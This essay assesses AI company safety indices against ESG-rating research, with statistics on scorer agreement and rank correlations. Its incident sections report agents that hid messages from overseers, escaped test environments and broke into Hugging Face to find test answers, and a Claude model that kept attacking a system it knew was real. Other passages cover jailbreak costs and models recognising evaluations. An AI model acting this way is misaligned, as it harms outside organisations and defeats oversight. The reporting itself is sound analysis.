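The composite takes the highest score any company earned on each criterion. If one company scored 75% on audits and 10% on risk limits, and another scored the reverse, the composite would score 75% on both. The actual composite scored 54% overall, three times the median company's score. The gap between the composite and the median company was widest for governance, at 75% versus 20%.

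Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that higher scores are feasible, since some company has already made each commitment. That is a good answer to a company that calls a particular commitment impossible. It is less clear that one company could adopt them all, because a promise that is easy for a small developer to keep might be hard for a large one. The ceiling is also based on what companies have written, so reaching it would not make them three times as safe.

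The study acknowledges that it has the usual weakness of a practice score. It checks whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good. A company can get credit for a danger threshold that is set too high to catch anything. A company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly.

SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. Even without favouritism, advice from the people who set the criteria could raise a company's score.

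### Scoring transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no questions to assess what 13 developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that other products can build on. Of these questions, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result.

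The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generation company Midjourney scored 14. Almost every question is about disclosure, so a developer can earn a point for an answer that reflects badly on it. Meta disclosed that training its model caused an estimated 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, and a figure ten times as large would have counted equally as disclosure. A developer can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, such as its energy use, by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

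This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, which is the index's stated purpose. IBM's score of 95 is not a safety grade, even if its disclosures are useful to people who study safety.

The effort companies put into reporting affected their scores considerably. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged a final score of 54, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources averaged 25. More transparent companies may simply be more willing to prepare reports, but engagement itself also seems to have helped. After the researchers sent out initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions. The average score rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of these changes gave the public new information, and others corrected the scorers' oversights.

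### Agreement between scorers of the same index

The Transparency Index is the only one of the three for which a reader can estimate how well individual scorers agree. Two researchers independently answered each of the 1,300 questions and gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. Much of that would happen by chance, because "no" was the usual answer. The initial scores averaged about 31, so two scorers who said "yes" at random 31% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43% of questions. They actually disagreed on 10.6%. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Berg and colleagues used for ESG ratings, is therefore roughly:

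1 − (0.106 ÷ 0.43) = 0.75

Agreement between the Transparency Index's two scorers falls between the conventional thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8. It is well above the 0.55 for ESG raters, but the comparison favors the Index because its scorers were colleagues who used the same questions and evidence, whereas ESG raters choose their own.

SaferAI's researchers reviewed one another's scores and revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the final figures do not show how much independent scorers would have disagreed. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and the others an F.

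Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from testing for the rater effect, or halo effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains. They may be better at everything the index covers, since a company with a large safety team can run more tests and write a better framework. But reviewers who already thought well of these companies could produce the same pattern. Publishing the grades without reviewers' names would help distinguish between the two explanations.

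The new AI Safety Index ranks companies in a similar order to an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). For the seven companies in both editions, the rank correlation between the scores is 0.89. The main change is that xAI fell behind Meta and Z.ai. The institute kept most of its indicators and reviewers, so the ranking may be stable because the companies' conduct changed little or because the reviewers had already formed their opinions.

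The Transparency Index has been much less stable. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), describes how the rankings flipped among the six companies scored in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. The rank correlation between those two years is −0.66.

The index's average score fell from 58 to 41 between 2024 and 2025. Some companies became more secretive, but the questions also got harder and fewer companies cooperated. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Judging by the average score alone would therefore overstate how much the industry changed.

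### Agreement between the indices

The table shows every company that appears in at least two of the three indices.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI framework score | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
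| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 |

With no ties, the rank correlation between two indices is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies that both indices rank, which is eight for the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. DeepSeek is seventh in one and fourth in the other, so its squared difference is 3² = 9. The squared differences for all eight companies sum to 18, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79.

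| Indices compared | Companies in common | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% range | Chance that random rankings would agree as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 4% |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 | 1% |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 | −0.48 to 0.94 | 15% |

The ranges show how little a handful of companies can establish. A standard approximation first converts the correlation r to a quantity z, whose uncertainty depends only on the number of companies:

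z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

range of z = z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

Under Fisher's z-transformation, a correlation of 0.7 among eight companies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.94, so the data would be compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. With the 924 companies that Berg and colleagues studied, a correlation of 0.54 would have an interval of 0.49 to 0.58.

The approximation is rough for such small groups. It also treats the companies as a random sample, although they include most of the best-known developers. For these eight companies alone, 0.79 is an exact description of how the published rankings compare. The uncertainty matters for any broader claim, such as that the two methods would agree about other developers, or that AI indices are more reliable than ESG ratings.

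Excluding DeepSeek alone raises the correlation between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index from 0.79 to 0.93. DeepSeek scores relatively well on transparency because it releases its models' weights and has described how it trained them, but it has no published safety framework and gets an F in four of the AI Safety Index's domains. Its two scores differ largely because the indices measure different things, so both could be right.

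Most of the agreement comes from both indices scoring Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five developers. Among those five, the correlation between the two indices' scores is only 0.20. The indices therefore provide some evidence that the leading three differ from the rest, but little evidence that, say, xAI is better or worse than Mistral.

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings have the highest correlation, but they are also the least independent pair. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the index's Safety Frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel decided the grades. If SaferAI overlooked an important part of a framework, both ratings could contain the same error.

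The two disagree only on whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes third. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same difference with an earlier edition of the index and attributed it to scope, since they scored only frameworks while the institute also considers things like research. Scope cannot be the whole explanation now, because the institute's separate grade for frameworks also puts Google DeepMind ahead, with a C to Meta's C−. But the disagreement is small, since SaferAI's scores for the two companies were only one percentage point apart, and both companies have since updated their frameworks.

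Timing also affects the other comparisons. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Transparency Index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, while the AI Safety Index uses evidence from a year later. Some apparent disagreements between the indices may therefore reflect changes in the companies.

The Transparency Index is a more independent check on the AI Safety Index because it has its own questions and scorers. But both teams rely heavily on the same public documents, so a company that publishes detailed reports will tend to do well in both indices. A developer with excellent but secret security would get little credit for it in either index, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the error.

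## Setting AI scores beside incidents, tests and broken pledges

The AI indices put the same three companies at the top, but the indices rely on many of the same company documents. A better check on the grades is to compare them with tests and events the scorers did not use. Researchers could compare ESG ratings with the emissions and fines of hundreds of companies. For AI developers, the equivalent evidence is one test of four models' safeguards, a few incidents, and some pledges that companies have kept or changed. This evidence can show that a particular company's grade was misleading, but not how often grades are misleading.

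### How well safeguards held

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way around them. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. The table shows the results beside the Future of Life Institute's scores.

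| Company | AI Safety Index | Model tested | Estimated cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 0.65 (7th) | Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

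The two rankings are consistent, which counts in the index's favour because its panel graded the companies before FAR.AI published. But with only four companies, the two whose models held up would by chance be the index's top two one time in six, and the whole order would match one time in twelve.

The index was less informative about the size of the differences. Google DeepMind's score was only 0.27 below OpenAI's but 1.36 above xAI's, yet its model's safeguards were much closer in strength to xAI's. The panel also gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI the same C+ for risk assessment, although their safeguards were far from equally strong.

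FAR.AI cautions that its results do not certify that a model is safe. It tested only a selection of attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill, so an expert might break the weaker models in many more ways. The cost of a jailbreak also does not measure how much damage the model's answers could do. A company with a very capable model has more reason to build strong safeguards, so the best-protected model may also be the most dangerous if someone gets past its safeguards.

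### Agents that broke into other systems

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests, both disclosed serious incidents the same month. The incidents involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both companies were testing how well their agents could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect their public products.

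OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company lost control of some of its agents. In May 2026, agents in training that were meant to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal software server. They also found a way onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on the same server in July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its tests.

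The agents soon got back online and set up a new message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Of the test problems they discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The break-in did not improve their scores, because most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would accept.

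Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The statement did not mention the warning signs from May, which OpenAI disclosed in August. According to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed in its August account.

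OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

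In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as a failure in how it ran the tests, not in how it trained the models. That is fair for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on despite having evidence that it was attacking a real company.

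The index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI runs a broad range of tests. Those tests also create opportunities for this kind of accident. A company that never tests its agents' hacking skills avoids the risk of losing control of the agents during such a test, but it also won't know how dangerous they are.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful than their grades. The reviewers had noted that outside testers finished their work on OpenAI's models only after the company had been using the models widely for some time, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was used only inside OpenAI. The reviewers could not have known about the break-in, because they received their evidence on 3 June, when the early signs were still secret.

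### Harm to the public and military work

The index also reflects harms that were already public. Reviewers criticised xAI because people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they cited lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and self-harm. For Meta, they cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Courts have not settled all of these claims, and because the panel used them in its grades, they can't serve as an independent check on the index.

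Anthropic received the best grade for current harms, a B−, even though the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

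That answer concerns whether the military followed Anthropic's rules, not whether Claude contributed to the deaths. Anthropic had taken its rules seriously enough to give up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But requiring a human decision is a practice, and compliance with it does not show what the outcome was.

The panel also treated military work unevenly. Reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on it, and xAI had promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints".

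### Weaker pledges to pause

Many safety frameworks have included a promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges.

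Anthropic made the clearest promise and changed it the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry. The panel describes the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

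Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also expected that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which has said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

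In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* added an exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards "more protective", which should prevent it from copying the least careful developer.

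Google DeepMind gradually weakened its wording on pausing deployment or development. In the first version of its framework, it said it "would" put one or the other on hold if safeguards were not ready, or else take other steps to keep the model below the danger threshold. In the second, it said only that its response "may involve" a hold. The section on response plans in the third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), does not mention one. The company argues that some safeguards do much less good for society unless every developer adopts them. It has strengthened other parts of the framework, and in April 2026 it added a lower capability level to help it spot less extreme risks sooner (Google DeepMind, 2025).

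There is less evidence about Meta. The panel says Meta has also backslid on its pause commitments, but does not explain in its findings what the company changed or why.

The companies reasonably argue that a pledge nobody can keep is misleading, and that if one developer pauses, a less careful one may just take the lead. But the original pledges were valuable because they applied even when a company had strong reasons not to stop, and competition is the main one. If every company may relax its safeguards because another has, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

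One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat may have made other companies less likely to restore their pledges, but it cannot explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs, because they did so earlier, in 2025.

The companies revised their promises in advance, which is different from reaching a danger threshold and breaking a promise still in force. They also later behaved better in some ways than one might expect from the weaker wording. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI delayed some training of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face incident. But both were responding to accidents that had already happened, and a pause before a catastrophe would probably be longer and more expensive.

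Despite the panel's criticism, Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 in the previous edition to 2.66. One reason is that safety frameworks count for only a sixth of the total, so losing a full letter grade there would lower the overall score by only 0.17, and improvements elsewhere could offset it. The panel also grades each company's current framework, so a detailed one can earn a good grade even if the company promised more in an earlier version. A reader who saw only the two scores would not know that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise.

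The panel's opinions may have affected how it described the changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members have serious concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the issue. But the main changes are visible in the companies' own documents, so readers can confirm them without trusting the panel.

### Whether companies kept other commitments

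Some voluntary commitments are easier to check because they took effect immediately. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight promises about AI, including promises to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using information the companies had published by the end of 2024.

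The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The four companies also scored in the AI Safety Index rank in nearly the same order there, with only Anthropic and OpenAI reversed. But two random rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six, and both sets of scores rely heavily on the companies' own documents.

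Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, but its company scores fit only the 17% figure.) Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't show that security is weak. Weak security would be alarming, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

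High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products automatically received full marks. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

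The promises were also vague enough that the two scorers gave different answers to 24.4% of the questions before discussing them. Even on the most favourable assumption about chance agreement, that gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.51, slightly below the 0.55 for ESG raters. The final scores are probably more reliable because they reflect those discussions, but scorers will struggle to agree on whether a company kept a promise if its wording leaves unclear what would count as keeping it.

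Google's dispute with British lawmakers had a similar cause. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes their letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit by delaying the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The lawmakers also complained that the company had published only a minimal document and would not confirm whether government agencies had tested the model. Google DeepMind said it was fulfilling its commitments. A pledge with a deadline and a list of what the report must contain would have made it much easier to decide who was right.

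Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies might have tested their models and offered rewards for reporting flaws anyway, which is the problem of additionality again. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to show what they did differently as a result.

### Why a careful company can have more known failures

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic might suggest that the index has its ranking backwards. But the public learns only of incidents that somebody notices and discloses:

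known incidents = number of test runs × incident rate × share noticed × share disclosed

In the invented example below, the careful company has a much lower incident rate but four times as many known incidents.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actual incidents | 5 | 10 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 20% |
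| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Known incidents | 4 | 1 |

Anthropic's case shows how large this bias could be. It contacted two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its records and disclosed what it found, the public might never have learned of the incidents. They now have an entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A developer that had never searched its records would have no such entry, however many systems its agents had broken into.

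The same database would have depended less on OpenAI's honesty, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it first. But outsiders might have taken much longer to connect the attack with OpenAI if the company had not disclosed its involvement.

Leading companies also have more capable models. OpenAI's agents escaped by finding previously unknown security flaws, so a weaker model might have stayed inside the same test environment. Capability explains less about Anthropic's incidents. Claude had an open internet connection and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so weaker models from other developers could probably have done some of the same damage.

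The number of users also matters, as company size does in tests of ESG ratings. A popular chatbot will probably face more lawsuits than an equally safe one that few people use. A fair comparison would divide known harms by the number of users or conversations and account for how closely journalists and lawyers watch each company.

A count of known incidents is therefore a poor way to rank developers. FAR.AI's tests are a fairer comparison because every model faced the same attacks, whether or not its developer wanted the result disclosed. Still, disclosing an accident doesn't excuse it, and the companies with the most capable models need the strongest controls.

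### From these records to catastrophic risk

Readers of an AI safety index may care most about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. A clean record is weak evidence about risks this rare. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. Over five years, the first has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the second about a 99.5% chance, so both will probably look equally safe even though the first is ten times as dangerous.

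Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller incidents and tests, without knowing how closely these relate to catastrophes. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can work around controls and cooperate in ways nobody intended. But we can't infer from it how likely a future model is to do something far worse, especially now that OpenAI has changed its safeguards.

Even an accurate estimate of that probability would cover only the developer's own risk. The developer's net effect on risk also depends on how it influences competitors and what they would do without it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that such frameworks helped shape early AI laws. If so, its influence may have reduced risk at other companies. But its models may also push competitors to move faster, and several reviewers said Anthropic and OpenAI were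 racing towards AI that can improve itself.

The results from FAR.AI raise the same problem. If Claude refuses to help an attacker, they can try Grok, which was far easier to jailbreak. Claude's safeguards will therefore prevent an attack only if the attacker gives up, gets caught while switching, or needs help that Grok cannot provide.

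## Which lessons transfer to AI developers and which break down

In 2021 the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that ESG had "generally been successful" at guiding companies, and that outside watchdogs might do the same for AI, perhaps better than regulation would. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) quoted Lee and disagreed. They argued that ESG auditors often have vague standards, limited access, and clients who choose and pay them, so ESG certificates risk becoming "cheap talk". They feared the same would happen to AI audits.

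NTIA's *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, repeats this warning but also describes an ESG practice that might transfer. ESG evaluators often can't tell whether all of a company's suppliers treat their workers well, so they examine what the company did to find out. NTIA suggested that AI evaluators might likewise judge processes "when outcomes escape measurement".

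That work is about audits of AI systems. Applying the research on ESG ratings to the published indices of AI developers is a further inference. A finding carries over only if the conditions that made it true of ESG ratings also hold for the AI indices.

### What readers take the grade to mean

Investors misread ESG ratings because the names suggest the ratings measure a company's effect on the world, while most raters measure risks to the company. The AI Safety Index doesn't have that problem, since the Future of Life Institute isn't estimating companies' profits. But "safety" can mean a reliable product, a careful company or a low chance of catastrophe, so readers can still misunderstand what the grade measures.

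eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned technology buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients needs to know how often the chatbot gives false medical information. A sixth of the index depends on a developer's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which is no help to the hospital but may be all that another reader cares about.

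A vague label also lets a company decide what the label means. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that cited a method from the American Civil Liberties Union to claim perfect accuracy across demographic groups. The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained people's photographs. *ESG Ratings: A Compass without Direction* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022) notes that companies supply much of the information behind ESG ratings and then use the ratings to support their claims. A developer ranked first for "safety" could use its ranking in the same way.

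The EU now makes ESG raters state what each rating covers. Publishers of AI indices could do the same by adding a line beside each grade saying that it rates a developer's practices and does not estimate how dangerous its models are.

### An average that hides its parts

In any average, a good grade on one topic can offset a bad one on another, and this is as true of safety scores for AI developers as of ESG ratings. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but all six of its domain grades changed.

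| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ |
| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 |

Some of these changes may come from the grading rather than the company, because a new reviewer joined the panel and the institute added two indicators on current harms. Still, a reader who saw only the totals would think nothing had changed. By publishing the six grades, the institute already does better than a rater that sells a single letter grade.

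But the domain grades still combine promises with conduct. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose during the same months that it withdrew its pledge to pause. A separate list of the commitments each company had weakened since the last edition would have made the withdrawal obvious.

Separating promises from results mattered in ESG ratings because companies with more policies and targets got better ratings without better results. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) concludes that investors who rely on the scores cannot reliably tell companies that are cutting emissions from those that have become good at disclosure. AI developers have produced too few measurable results for a similar study, but the same gap between promises and results appears in individual cases.

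Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI. The company's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left the limits out. An index that graded only the final document would miss both the missing model card and the removal of the limits.

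### Why the evidence matters more than the weights

Differences in weights explained only 6% of the disagreement between ESG raters. Weights make little difference when the same companies do well on most topics, and the leading AI developers are an extreme case. Going by the letter grades, Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI in all six domains, OpenAI did at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind did better than Meta. When companies line up like this, no choice of weights can reverse their order. (There is one small exception. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for risk assessment, but OpenAI's underlying score was higher, so it could come first if that domain counted for nearly everything.)

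The weights could matter further down. Z.ai beat Meta by a full point on current harms and trailed it by an average of 0.78 points in the other five domains. If current harms has weight w and the other domains share the rest equally:

Meta's lead = 0.78 × (1 − w) − 1.0 × w

Z.ai would overtake Meta only if w, the weight on current harms, rose from a sixth to more than about 0.44.

The choice of evidence can make a much bigger difference. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's and Meta's written frameworks almost equally, but Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which considered more than frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. People who want to improve the grading should therefore argue first about what counts as evidence of safety. Nobody seems to have broken down the disagreement between AI indices by source, as Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings, and with so few companies the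 result would be very imprecise.

### Agreement within a small field

ESG raters can agree with one another and still be wrong if they use the same data or fill gaps with the same assumptions. Scorers of AI developers share even more. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, helped it with whistleblowing policies. Sharing saves work and may improve each index, but it can also lead scorers to repeat one another's mistakes.

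A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of extra scorers. If there are k scorers with equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r:

effective number of independent scorers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three scorers with unrelated errors count as three independent scorers. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, three scorers count as only 1.5 and ten as 1.8, and no number of scorers counts as more than two. A test that uses different evidence, such as an attempt to break a model's safeguards, would add more than another panel reading the same documents.

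It would also help to know how much the experts disagreed before they learned how others had answered. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and suggests Delphi studies as one way to apply them. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own, so the first-round answers would show their initial disagreement.

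### No catastrophe to check against

Researchers could test ESG ratings because companies cause the relevant outcomes all the time. A cement plant emits carbon every day, and regulators fine thousands of companies a year. No comparable record exists for catastrophes from AI, and a record of no catastrophes takes a very long time to become informative. To be 95% confident that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below p, the number of years needed without one is:

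ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

For an annual chance of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 years for one company. Nine equally safe companies together would need about 333 years, and their technology would have to stay the same throughout. Stelling and colleagues add that some of the harms could be global or irreversible. The aviation industry improved by studying its crashes, but an AI developer might not be able to recover from such a disaster and learn from it.

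Smaller incidents may be a partial substitute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat near-misses as early warnings of worse failures. An AI index could, for example, count escapes from test environments and check whether companies with better grades had fewer per thousand test runs. This would work only if escapes and catastrophes had similar causes. Shift warned that minor injuries at a mine are a poor guide to its risk of disaster. Escapes from test environments seem more closely related to a loss of human control than minor injuries are to mine disasters, but nobody has measured that relationship.

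Tests could also mislead scorers, as the official emissions test did with Volkswagen's diesels, because models may recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Nine companies instead of thousands

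Even with a good outcome to measure, nine companies are too few for the methods that exposed the weaknesses of ESG ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r, a study needs roughly this many companies:

3 + (2.8 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

MSCI's environmental scores had a correlation of −0.24 with emissions intensity. Detecting a link of that strength takes about 134 companies. With nine companies, a study would have a good chance of detecting only correlations stronger than about 0.82, and no ESG rater came close to that. If a study of that size found no link between AI developers' grades and incidents, it would therefore provide almost no evidence that the two are unrelated.

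Following the same companies for longer would help less than it seems. The AI Safety Index has had four editions, but one company's four grades are not independent evidence. Researchers could learn more by comparing models instead of companies, since a developer releases several models a year, or by running the same attack hundreds of times against each model.

Having few AI developers to score also has an advantage, because scorers can read each document closely and argue about individual cases. That is a better use of their time than calculating correlations. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their 780 scores, or about 130 words for each. MSCI rates more than 17,000 issuers and could not explain every indicator in that much detail.

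### Reputation in place of customers

Several problems with ESG ratings came from selling them. Moody's and S&P gave higher ESG ratings to their credit clients, and a rater has a commercial reason to make its past scores look predictive. These incentives are weak for the Future of Life Institute, which publishes its index for free, uses volunteer reviewers, and doesn't need to keep the companies as customers. The institute may have other biases, since it campaigns on AI risk.

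Free grades also influence companies less. ESG funds bought and sold shares when MSCI changed a rating, while the institute relies on what it calls "reputational pressure". Such pressure can work. Some companies cut their toxic emissions after KLD gave them poor ratings, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

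The early signs from the AI Safety Index are not encouraging. Of the eight companies in both of the latest editions, seven got lower scores in July 2026 than in December 2025, and only Meta improved. For the first time since the first edition, xAI, which had fallen to an F, did not return the institute's survey. The scores might have fallen further without the index, and reviewers may have become stricter. So these results don't show that public grading has no effect, but a company that dislikes its grade can stop cooperating.

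Investors may eventually use AI safety scores more. Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022), in *What about investors?*, found that AI was still unfamiliar to investors and that ESG analysts did not routinely consider how responsibly companies used it. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) proposes a framework for including responsible AI use in ESG analysis. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, hope that insurers, corporate buyers and investors will reward safer developers once they can compare standard disclosures.

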